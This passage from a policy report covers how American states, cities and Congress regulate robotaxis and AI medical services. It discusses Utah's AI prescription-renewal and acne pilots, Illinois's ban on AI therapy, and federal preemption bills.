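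The monitor that Minneapolis wanted might have kept this benefit, since the software would still have done the driving. But it would have removed most of the saving from not paying a driver, so Waymo might have stayed away. If Waymo had come, a monitor could have stopped a car from passing a school bus, though not necessarily every time, because people who watch a reliable machine for hours tend to stop paying attention.

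Robotaxis could improve access for some passengers but not others. Supporters in Minnesota argue that a driverless car cannot turn away a passenger because of a guide dog, as some human drivers do, and that people who cannot drive would have another way to travel. But a car with no room for a wheelchair does not help a passenger who uses one. Texas exempted companies that use driverless cars from the accessibility pilot programme in its ride-hailing law, and its cities cannot add their own accessibility requirements.

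## AI that prescribes and treats: Utah and Illinois

American cities had licensed taxis for decades before robotaxis arrived, so they had powers to lose, but they have never had comparable powers over medicine. States decide who may practise it, and the federal government regulates drugs and medical devices. When Utah let an AI system start renewing prescriptions in January 2026, the objections came mainly from doctors, including the state's medical licensing board.

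### How Utah suspends a rule

Utah runs a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a regulator suspends some rules for a named company under agreed conditions. The legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run it. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can suspend a rule only if the agency that normally enforces it also signs. For medicine, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

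Doctronic, which offers a free health chatbot and $39 video visits with doctors, was the first company to get permission for prescriptions. Its chief executive and the heads of the two state bodies signed the contract in October 2025, and no city was a party. The signed contract is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

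The Division agreed not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against Doctronic's AI for renewing prescriptions, and relaxed some rules on remote care. It also agreed not to discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled. The office now tells the public that its agreements do not change the licensing standards for responsible professionals, which seems to conflict with the promise about discipline. A patient can still sue, but Utah has given up one of its own ways to hold the doctor accountable.

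Federal, state and local laws still apply unless the contract waives them. Doctronic must report monthly on how many renewals its AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or injuries it learns of. Utah publishes the contract and summaries of the results. San Francisco waited years for comparable ride-hailing records.

The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Once it gives notice, the ordinary rules apply again, and the AI would be practising without a licence if it continued. This is probably the strongest shutdown power in any of these disputes, because a company in Utah's sandbox has no licence to defend. In London, Uber kept operating while it appealed, and Texas must give a robotaxi company time to correct a fault. It is less certain that the Utah office would use its power, because its job includes both encouraging innovation and protecting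 the public.

Each agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may grant two extensions of the same length. Doctronic's first term ran to October 2026.

### Renewing existing prescriptions

Doctronic's AI may renew about 190 common medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. The list includes birth control and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but no controlled substances. The AI cannot start a new medicine or change a dose.

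A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness, and applies clinical guidelines. If the answers conflict or the case looks complicated, it passes the patient to a doctor. Otherwise it recommends renewal, but the patient or pharmacist can still ask for a doctor's review.

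The contract relaxes supervision in three stages, much as California makes robotaxi companies test with a safety driver before they test without one. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. The office has since tightened the first stage by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines, so a good record with heartburn tablets no longer helps move blood thinners to the second stage.

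Even so, 250 cases are too few to reveal rare errors. If the AI made a dangerous mistake once in every 500 renewals, it would have about a 60% chance of making none in 250. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. With one dangerous mistake in every 500 renewals, 20,000 renewals would include about 40.

If doctors reviewed all 1,000 cases in the second stage, they would probably catch the problem, though some patients would already have received the wrong medicine. But Fortune and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* both reported that doctors would check only 10% of cases after the first stage. If they checked 100 of the 1,000 cases, they would have less than a one in five chance of finding such a mistake.

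Fierce Healthcare also reported that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewing about 72 of every 100 requests. Doctors agreed with roughly 66 of those and wanted more information on the other six or seven. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases and would have approved all but about two. The AI declined to renew the remaining 28 and passed them to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 19 of those decisions and thought the other nine were overcautious.

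These figures are encouraging because most of the errors were on the side of caution, but the sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic. The second doctor also saw only renewals that the first had questioned, so this check could only improve the AI's score. A second review of the 66 approved renewals might have found some that the first doctor should have questioned. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, Utah officials said that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. To establish that, two doctors would have to review the same random sample independently. The state has started an outside review of the data.

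About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers found weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system. The office also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

AI prescription renewals could save lives, but the benefit is easy to overstate. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 people in the United States die preventable deaths each year because they don't take their medicine, and that difficulty getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. Utah has about 1% of the country's population, so even if both figures are right, easier prescriptions could prevent fewer than 400 deaths a year there. AI renewals would prevent only some of those, because Pavelle's 30% includes people who cannot afford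 their medicine.

As of about August 2026, Utah's pilot was still in its first stage, in which a doctor approves every renewal. At this stage the AI acts more as an adviser to the prescriber than as a prescriber itself.

### The medical board's objections

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter on 20 April calling for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and decide whether the medicine still works. Without that check, patients may stay on outdated treatment for years.

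Officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory. The doctors' continued approval addressed the call for immediate suspension but not the board's larger worry about what would happen once doctors stopped approving each renewal.

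Alan Smith, the board's chairman, described the exchange in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). "We were essentially told: 'Yes this is going on,'" he said, adding that the board had no say in it.

Like San Francisco when it objected to robotaxis, the board had relevant knowledge but no veto. But the board got more from the state than San Francisco got from the California Public Utilities Commission. Its members now have a working group that meets regularly with the office to discuss proposed pilots, and the state asked for their help with about 40 of them.

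Some of its clinical objections also led to changes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), issued on 6 May, recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from Doctronic's list, which no longer includes it. The office also proposed that the AI ask patients on blood thinners about signs of bleeding before each renewal and refer anyone who reports them to a doctor. These patients would have to see a doctor after about 90 days and have a doctor's review twice a year after that.

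#### Missing medical records

Critics also wanted the AI to see each patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which medicines a pharmacy dispensed, but not blood tests, blood pressure readings or a doctor's notes. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, but the AI cannot.

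The office conceded that missing information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers, but it decided against making records compulsory. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could have shut out many of the people the service might help most. Many other services also work with incomplete records, including telehealth companies and pharmacists who give emergency refills. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and that it record the reason if they decline.

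The office's argument about access is strong, but its other main argument is weaker. The office said that records would add little safety because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, and doctors normally monitor patients on both with blood tests. The same memorandum mentions kidney tests for metformin and proposes requiring a blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic also on the list.

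#### Who pays for a mistake

Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office asked it to remove the malpractice clause and to stop applying the cap to renewals. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, had criticised the contract for leaving Doctronic's responsibility for injuries unclear, according to TechTarget.

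A trial that puts an AI in a doctor's role needs to establish who pays for the AI's errors. Surprisingly, Utah did not settle this before launch, though it had more leverage before it signed than after. The office now requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves.

### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI issue initial prescriptions. Nolla Health, the company behind the AI, charges from $4.99 a month to diagnose and treat mild acne in adults. The AI can prescribe only creams and gels such as tretinoin and clindamycin. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

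Supervision again loosens in stages. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes a doctor approving every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviewing decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checking a weekly sample. In the office's own account, however, two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage, and the final check is a monthly sample of at least 10%.

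The office requires more than a set number of treated patients before a company can move on. Doctors must also agree with the AI at least 95% of the time, and the AI must not have missed any case that its rules told it to refuse. Doctors initially agreed with 91% of Doctronic's recommended renewals. The company must report a severe injury or major system failure to the state within 24 hours, and doctors must then go back to approving every prescription. This lets Utah respond quickly without ending the trial, much as California's Department of Motor Vehicles can now place targeted limits on robotaxis.

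Utah's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms, and the state must see those terms before launch. This fixes the gap in the Doctronic contract. Nolla must file monthly and quarterly reports. Its first quarter ends in early January 2027, so it is too soon to judge the results.

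Acne is a sensible place to start, because the wrong cream may irritate someone's skin but is very unlikely to kill them, and the patient can see whether it is working. Success with acne would be weak evidence that an AI could safely start someone on a blood thinner. Doctronic's founders have said they hope to offer new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics. Overusing antibiotics also puts other people at risk, because it breeds resistant bacteria.

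Utah has also approved three other companies. Legion Health and August AI may renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness may provide physical therapy exercises.

### Illinois: no AI therapists

In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act was among the first laws to do so explicitly, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve mental or behavioural health. Only a licensed professional may provide or advertise it to the public.

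Unlicensed therapy was already illegal, so the newer part of the law concerns what licensed therapists may do with AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing and other administrative work, and to prepare notes and track clients' progress, but they need written consent if the software records or transcribes a session. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own or detect clients' emotions. They must review any treatment plan it drafts, and they remain responsible for everything it produces.

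The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates violations and can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each. The law has had some deterrent effect. Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support, blocked users in Illinois and asked them to write to their legislators, much as Uber once used its app against New York's mayor.

The ban is easier to apply to a product like Ash, which openly offers mental health support, than to a general chatbot. The act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, and a company can describe its chatbot as a companion or an assistant. Uber tried something similar when it called itself a software company, but European judges considered how much control it had over the rides. Illinois could similarly judge a chatbot by what it does in conversation, but its officials would need to see the conversations, which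 users have good reason to keep private.

It is hard to say which policy serves patients better. A ban prevents a chatbot from giving harmful advice in a crisis, but people who cannot find or afford a therapist may get no help or turn to an unsupervised general chatbot. Utah passed a law in 2025 that lets mental health chatbots operate if they disclose that they are AI and limit how they use personal information. This is a reasonable middle course, though disclosure alone does not improve the advice.

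Nevada passed a ban similar to Illinois's a couple of months earlier. Other states have moved towards Utah's approach. Texas, Arizona and Delaware have created sandboxes, as Hooper Lundy notes, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Congress could override whatever a state decides, as several AI bills would do.

### What federal law still controls

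Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law allows a pharmacy to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law" to prescribe it. State law determines who is licensed, and Utah has not licensed any AI, only agreed not to punish the AI for lacking a licence. This may be why every renewal carries a human doctor's name, even in the later stages, when no doctor will see most renewals before they reach the pharmacy.

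The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates medical devices, including software meant to diagnose or treat disease. Congress exempted some software in 2016, but only if it advises a health professional who can check the basis for its advice. Doctronic's AI deals directly with patients, and the company would find that exemption very hard to claim once the AI sends renewals straight to pharmacies. Doctronic considers its service part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. ABC News reported that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

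The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah's pilots therefore depend on federal tolerance as well as state permission. A later administration could decide that the software needs approval, which would stop a pilot faster than the medical board could.

The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced in Congress in January 2025, would give the arrangement a firmer legal basis by letting an AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. The state would have to authorise the AI, and the FDA would have to approve or clear it as a device. Either the state or the FDA could therefore refuse, as New York State and New York City can each refuse a robotaxi service. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027. A proposal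 by Senator Ted Cruz would instead let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years.

Utah's officials are considering a similar division of work. In one model they showed the medical board, the FDA would first evaluate whether an AI works. The AI would then serve a "digital residency" under state supervision, after which the state would license it to practise and could discipline it. Britain divides authority over driverless cars in much the same way, but local authorities there can also refuse the service.

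American cities have no such role in medicine, and it is hard to see how they would get one. The Utah contracts leave local law in force, but few local laws affect a chatbot that uses no road space and sends its prescriptions to ordinary pharmacies. San Diego's council asked in September for local control over AI deployment, but no California city licenses doctors.

A city or county is left mostly with its power as a buyer. It can decide whether its public clinics use an AI prescriber and whether its employees' health plan pays for one, and it can attach conditions to either contract, including access to data. A large city might get useful records that way, but residents could still use the service without the city's approval.

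## Congress: one national rule for driverless cars and for AI

Utah's AI prescriptions and most of the state and city rules in the other American cases can continue only if the federal government allows them. Congress could replace those rules with a single national one, or ban them without replacing them. Members of Congress have tried to override local rules on driverless cars since 2017 and on AI in general since 2025, so far without success.

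### The vehicle and the driver

The federal government regulates vehicles. Its safety regulator, NHTSA, sets standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, investigates defects and can order recalls. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards. States license drivers, register cars and require insurance, and states or their cities write traffic rules and license taxis.

Where a federal standard covers some aspect of a car's performance, federal law bars states and cities from enforcing a different one. But no federal standard covers how well a car must drive itself, because Congress designed the system in 1966, when every car had a human driver. As a result, California could require driverless testing while Texas could choose not to.

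Driving software does not fit the division between federal regulation of vehicles and state regulation of drivers. It is equipment that a manufacturer installs, so NHTSA can recall it, but it also does a job that states test and license people to do. Waymo's cars broke Texas traffic law when they drove past stopped school buses in Austin, and federal law treats the same failure as a safety defect. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) describes the result as a free-for-all across every level of government.

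Federal rules can also block a car that a state would allow. Many federal standards assume that a car has a steering wheel and pedals. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, built a vehicle for passengers only, and in July 2026 it was still waiting for NHTSA to rule on the design, according to eWeek. The Trump administration is rewriting those standards and plans separate performance standards for driverless cars.

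A car with ordinary controls, like most of Waymo's, needs no federal approval before it goes into service, so state permitting is usually the only government review of a robotaxi company before it carries passengers. If Congress abolished state permits without creating a federal one, regulators would have to wait for something to go wrong before stepping in.

### Nine years of driverless-car bills

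Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in July 2017, and the House passed it unanimously. It would have preempted state and local policies that placed "unreasonable restrictions" on driverless cars. Courts would have had to decide rule by rule which restrictions were unreasonable.

The Senate's version, the AV START Act, began with the same wording. Senators then amended it so that preemption depended on a manufacturer submitting a safety evaluation report to NHTSA, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*. The amendment made it much clearer when state rules would be preempted, but it would have let a company override them by filing a report, without any federal finding that its cars were safe.

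Cities, safety advocates and trial lawyers organised against the bill. Two of its Democratic supporters asked for clearer wording to protect local enforcement of traffic law. Dianne Feinstein, a senator from California, led the opposition, although much of the industry was in her state. California already had its own rules for driverless cars and had more to lose than most states. Supporters redrafted the bill in December 2018 and considered attaching it to a spending law, but it never reached the Senate floor. Latta tried again in 2021, but that bill did not get out of committee.

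Several cities had commercial robotaxis by the time he introduced a third version on 5 February 2026. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, had sponsored the draft with him. On 10 February a House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11, and Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, Smart Cities Dive reported. An earlier version had passed the House without a dissenting vote.

#### What the 2026 bill would require

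The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would require every manufacturer to write a safety case, as California does. It would have to explain how the car recognises emergency vehicles and school buses and how it obeys state and local traffic law, which robotaxis had problems with in San Francisco and Austin.

But a manufacturer would hand over its safety case only if the Department of Transportation asked to see it. Unlike California's rules, the bill sets no minimum test mileage and no approval stage. It would require a safety case for each version of the software but doesn't define a version. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a routine release, so it matters whether a routine release would count as a new version.

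#### Which local rules would survive

The bill would bind cities as well as states, because it names states and their "political subdivisions". It would void any rule that "prohibits in whole or in part" the manufacture, sale, import or introduction into interstate commerce of a driverless vehicle whose maker has written a safety case. *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, concluded that the January draft, which used the same words, would stop states and cities from restricting such vehicles. Adam Raviv, a Sidley partner, said the bill would cut the patchwork of local rules "to tatters", according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*.

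That may be too strong. The list covers making and selling cars but does not mention operating them or carrying passengers for money. Waymo runs its own fleet and sells no cars to the public. California's permit to charge passengers would probably survive because it regulates a taxi service. The state's separate permit to put driverless cars on the road is at greater risk, since a company without one cannot use its vehicles there.

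New York City's rule that every taxi needs a licensed driver is harder to classify. It is an ordinary taxi rule that contains nothing about software, but it keeps out all driverless taxis. In 2010, judges blocked the city's incentives for hybrid taxis under a ban on any local rule "related to" fuel economy. "Prohibits" is narrower, so the city would have a better chance of defending its driver rule.

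The bill would also explicitly preserve state and local authority over traffic law, vehicle registration, insurance and congestion management. A cap on robotaxis to relieve congestion, like New York's cap on ride-hailing cars, therefore looks fairly safe. But the bill would preserve only the powers a city already has. Austin could not use the congestion clause, because Texas has taken that power away from its cities.

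The clearest loss would be state and local rules on crash reporting. No state or city could require manufacturers to report certain crashes, including those that cause a death, a trip to hospital or an airbag deployment. California's reporting requirement would no longer apply. States and cities could probably still require reports of cars stuck in traffic, because a stalled car is not a crash.

Manufacturers would instead report to a national database within 30 days of the crash or ten days of learning about it, whichever was later. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after its 2023 crash, but under the bill the company's report would not have been due for another eight days. It is also unclear whether the state could have insisted on seeing the video, since that might count as requiring a company to report crash information.

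State and local agencies could obtain records from the database but would have to protect whatever federal rules treat as confidential business information. Cities might therefore see crash records that they could not publish. But all companies would report in one format, along with their mileage, at least for the first five years, so officials could compare their crash rates.

#### Trucks, liability and first responders

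Driverless trucks have made more progress in Congress. On 22 May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 62–2 for a $580 billion highway bill that contains a federal framework for driverless trucks and buses. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show that a vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Latta's bill would require only that the car pose no unreasonable risk.

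*House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the truck provisions would also require a person on board when the cargo is hazardous or the passengers are mainly children. Remote drivers would have to be in the United States, and their monitoring time would count towards the legal limit on driving hours. California's robotaxi rules contain neither requirement. The bill would also extend existing federal preemption of truck safety rules to driverless trucks.

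Uniform rules are easier to defend for trucks than for taxis. A truck may cross four states in a day and cannot change its safety equipment at each border. A robotaxi usually operates in one metropolitan area.

The 62 votes therefore don't show that a robotaxi bill would pass. The House committee responsible for car safety left the SELF DRIVE Act out of its part of the highway bill, although its leaders still hoped to add it. Streetsblog USA's *Uber and Lyft Want Congress to Let Them Off the Hook* (2026) reported that Uber and Lyft supported an amendment to the bill that would shield them from liability for crashes and assaults, partly by classifying them as operators of digital networks. Nearly 1,900 survivors of sexual assault asked congressional leaders to remove it. Uber had already argued for a version of that classification before regulators in California and judges in Europe, and lost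 both times.

Some cities have started to ask Congress for help as well. On 28 July 2026 San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, publicly backed Representative Kevin Mullin's bill to control driverless cars, especially around emergency crews, although he had promoted Waymo's growth as good for the city (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). A federal rule could get him more than another protest to a state agency.

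### Waymo's rule and Uber's

Waymo and Tesla asked the Senate for national safety standards in February 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Tesla's witness complained that differing state rules created uncertainty. At the same hearing, the industry's trade association asked for a full federal framework as part of the highway bill (Farrah, 2026, *Hit the Road, Mac*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had already praised Latta's draft for preventing a patchwork of state regulations (*Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act*, 2026).

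Waymo seems to object much less to local rules than to being kept out of a city. The Washington, D.C., council is considering a bill that would limit the number of robotaxis and tax them 15 cents per mile to discourage empty cars from circling. If Waymo's cars ran empty as often as they have in California, the tax would come to about 29 cents per passenger mile. Waymo backs the bill anyway, according to The Next Web's *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules*.

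Uber, which gave up building its own self-driving car in 2020, wants laws that require robotaxis to share a platform with human drivers. It is making this case mainly to states and the D.C. council. Its most extreme proposal was an 85% quota for New Jersey. Javi Correoso, Uber's policy chief, told the council that one driverless car displaces about four drivers and that passengers should have a legal right to choose a human one. Greg Rogers of The Innovation Majority, a think tank, calls the plan an attempt at "regulatory capture" because robotaxi companies would in effect have to pay Uber for access to passengers.

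Both descriptions are probably accurate, since a hybrid rule would protect drivers for a while and would also protect Uber. The rule might conflict with the SELF DRIVE Act, because Waymo could argue that a quota for human drivers prohibits its vehicles "in part". Uber therefore has a commercial reason to want states to keep power over taxi service, whatever happens to vehicle standards. Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026) describes a policy paper in which the company accepts that local needs will shape deployment and promises to work with officials and drivers. In Texas in 2017, Uber had argued for a single statewide rule.

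Waymo spent more than $1 million on federal lobbying between April and June 2026, over twice as much as a year earlier and close to Uber's total, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026). Unions may have had more effect than either company. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) credits labour groups with blocking bills that would have helped the industry in at least eight states.

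### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025 the House tried to override local AI rules, going much further than any of the car bills. Section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending package, would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws regulating "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems."

The moratorium covered cities as well as states, and the use of AI as well as its development. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) gives the example of Portland, Oregon, which would have been unable to enforce its restrictions on private businesses using facial recognition in places open to the public. The moratorium would also have blocked laws like Illinois's ban on AI therapists, which the governor signed that August.

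The provision offered no federal rules in return, which may have been a legal weakness as well as a political one. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out that the Supreme Court does not let Congress forbid states to legislate in a field unless Congress also regulates the private companies in it. Hung likewise thinks the moratorium strained the constitutional limits on preemption.

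More than 260 state legislators and many state attorneys general opposed the plan. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption in general, because Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the push for the plan, also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. He has continued to argue for a federal standard.

### The defence bill and the executive order

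In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the annual defence bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported the plan before he had released any wording, so nobody outside the talks could tell which laws the ban covered or whether it applied to cities. President Trump supported it and called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the ban a "poison pill". Congress passed the defence bill without it.

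Trump signed an executive order on 11 December that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The administration has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, or persuade the state to drop the law to keep the money.

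The order was aimed mainly at states, and it did not distinguish between rules on building AI and rules on using it. It also asked officials to draft a bill for Congress that would leave states free to protect children and to decide what AI their own agencies buy. Cities influence AI in medicine mostly as buyers, so a similar exception for them would protect most of that influence.

### The June 2026 House draft

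A narrower draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. The 269-page draft, called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would not block state laws on the use or deployment of AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

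The draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on labelling AI-generated content. The sponsors said it would "federalize" California, New York and Illinois laws on the most advanced models. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal version.

In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. These requirements would give the draft a much firmer legal basis than the moratorium had.

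It would leave most of the powers in the earlier cases with the governments that hold them now. Utah could still decide whether an AI may renew prescriptions, Illinois could still ban AI therapists, and California could still issue robotaxi permits. Cities would lose almost no power, since they rarely try to regulate how companies train models.

The boundary between development and use would cause disputes, though. Utah's officials proposed that patients on blood thinners be asked about bleeding. That is a condition on use, but Doctronic might have to change its software to meet it. If a state required a more basic change, such as retraining the model on cases it had handled badly, the company could argue that the state was regulating development. Safety groups warned more broadly that the override would reach further in practice than its sponsors intended.

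Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing floor on state AI laws into a federal ceiling. He is right about laws on development, at least for three years, but laws on use would have neither a federal floor nor a federal ceiling.

### The Senate's plans

In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on a Senate draft that was stronger on both regulation and preemption. The bill would legally require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

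John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating it with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They had published no text, so it was unclear whether the override would apply to cities, or whether it would cover a state's rules on AI doctors as well as its rules on AI developers. The draft's safeguards covered only how models are built and released. If its override also covered how they are used, states would lose the power to regulate software that prescribes drugs without gaining any federal protection against bad prescriptions.

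Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks. On 7 October she released six principles of her own, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would set standards for advanced models. Government and outside experts would test the models continuously, independent auditors would check compliance, and developers would have to report serious incidents. The principles cover the use of AI in "consequential decisions" as well as the building of models. They contain no legislative text, and her aides had not decided how to enforce them.

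| Proposal | Does it reach cities? | Rules on building AI | Rules on using AI in a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Yes, expressly | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for ten years |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Aimed mainly at states | Lawsuits and loss of funds | Lawsuits and loss of funds |
| House draft, June 2026 | Little practical effect | State laws blocked for three years, with federal duties instead | Left to states |
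| Senate draft, September 2026 | Unsettled | State laws overridden, with a federal power to block models | Unsettled |
| Cantwell's principles, October 2026 | Unsettled | Federal standards, testing and audits | A principle, with no detail yet |

### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then, including the SELF DRIVE Act, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, which handles both driverless cars and AI in the Senate. She has supported a law specifically for driverless cars but doubts that the proposed preemption would leave states enough authority to respond to safety problems.

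Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the result to bring a federal standard closer without ending the patchwork of state laws. That seems right, since Democrats are more likely than the outgoing majority to write binding safety rules and less likely to give up state laws in exchange. But Trump has demanded a single standard and can veto a bill. A compromise would probably look more like the June draft than the moratorium, with federal rules on building advanced models and state rules on most uses of them. Trahan's involvement shows that some Democrats will accept such preemption, although an advocacy group ran ads in her home state to dissuade her.

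### Fifty rulebooks

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal AI law would help consumers and industry only if it replaced state rules. He says a patchwork of state rules has proved costly, confusing and self-defeating with other digital technologies. Cruz and Trump make much the same argument, and Trump adds that China will overtake the United States if states keep regulating.

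Ride-hailing is one of those digital technologies, but its record gives his argument little support. It is unclear whether local rules slowed Uber and Lyft, and the Eno Center notes that robotaxi companies have kept expanding without a federal law.

Refusals to allow robotaxis have caused companies more trouble than conflicting requirements. Waymo can operate under both a California permit and a Texas authorisation. But it cannot run driverless taxis in New York City under any conditions, and bills to allow or regulate driverless cars have failed in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia, Washington and Illinois. Calling this a patchwork makes a political disagreement about whether to allow robotaxis sound like an administrative problem.

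State hardware rules could conflict, however. One New Jersey bill would require driverless cars to have cameras and at least two other kinds of sensor, which would exclude Tesla's camera-only robotaxis. If another state required a different set, a manufacturer might have to build different cars for neighbouring states. This risk is the strongest argument for a national vehicle standard, and a city can accept one and still control how many taxis it admits.

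Fu and Phillips-Robins tested the argument on AI laws, citing a count by New York University's Center on Tech Policy that found 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024. Twenty-two states banned using AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images, and 17 regulated it in political advertising. Sixteen set up bodies to study AI, and 15 funded research into its use. A company could comply with nearly all of these laws at once. Only Colorado had placed extensive duties on developers, and by September 2025 it had postponed its law.

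That evidence is now more than a year old. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the safety of advanced models, which strengthens the case for a federal rule on development. But these laws apply to some of the richest companies in the world, and three sets of similar paperwork are unlikely to slow them much.

A better argument for federal control of model development is that it may require expertise few states have. A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that testing whether a model could help someone design a biological or nuclear weapon might require national security expertise. It would be wasteful for each state to acquire that. Fu and Phillips-Robins also see development as the strongest candidate for a national rule, because a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere.

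Differing state rules are probably a greater burden where companies use AI in a licensed service. Doctronic would have to negotiate with each state in turn, which will be harder for a small company than it would be for Google. Doctors face the same difficulty when they move to another state. Congress could reduce this burden by helping states recognise each other's approvals, without deciding for all of them whether an AI may prescribe.

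### State experiment and accountability

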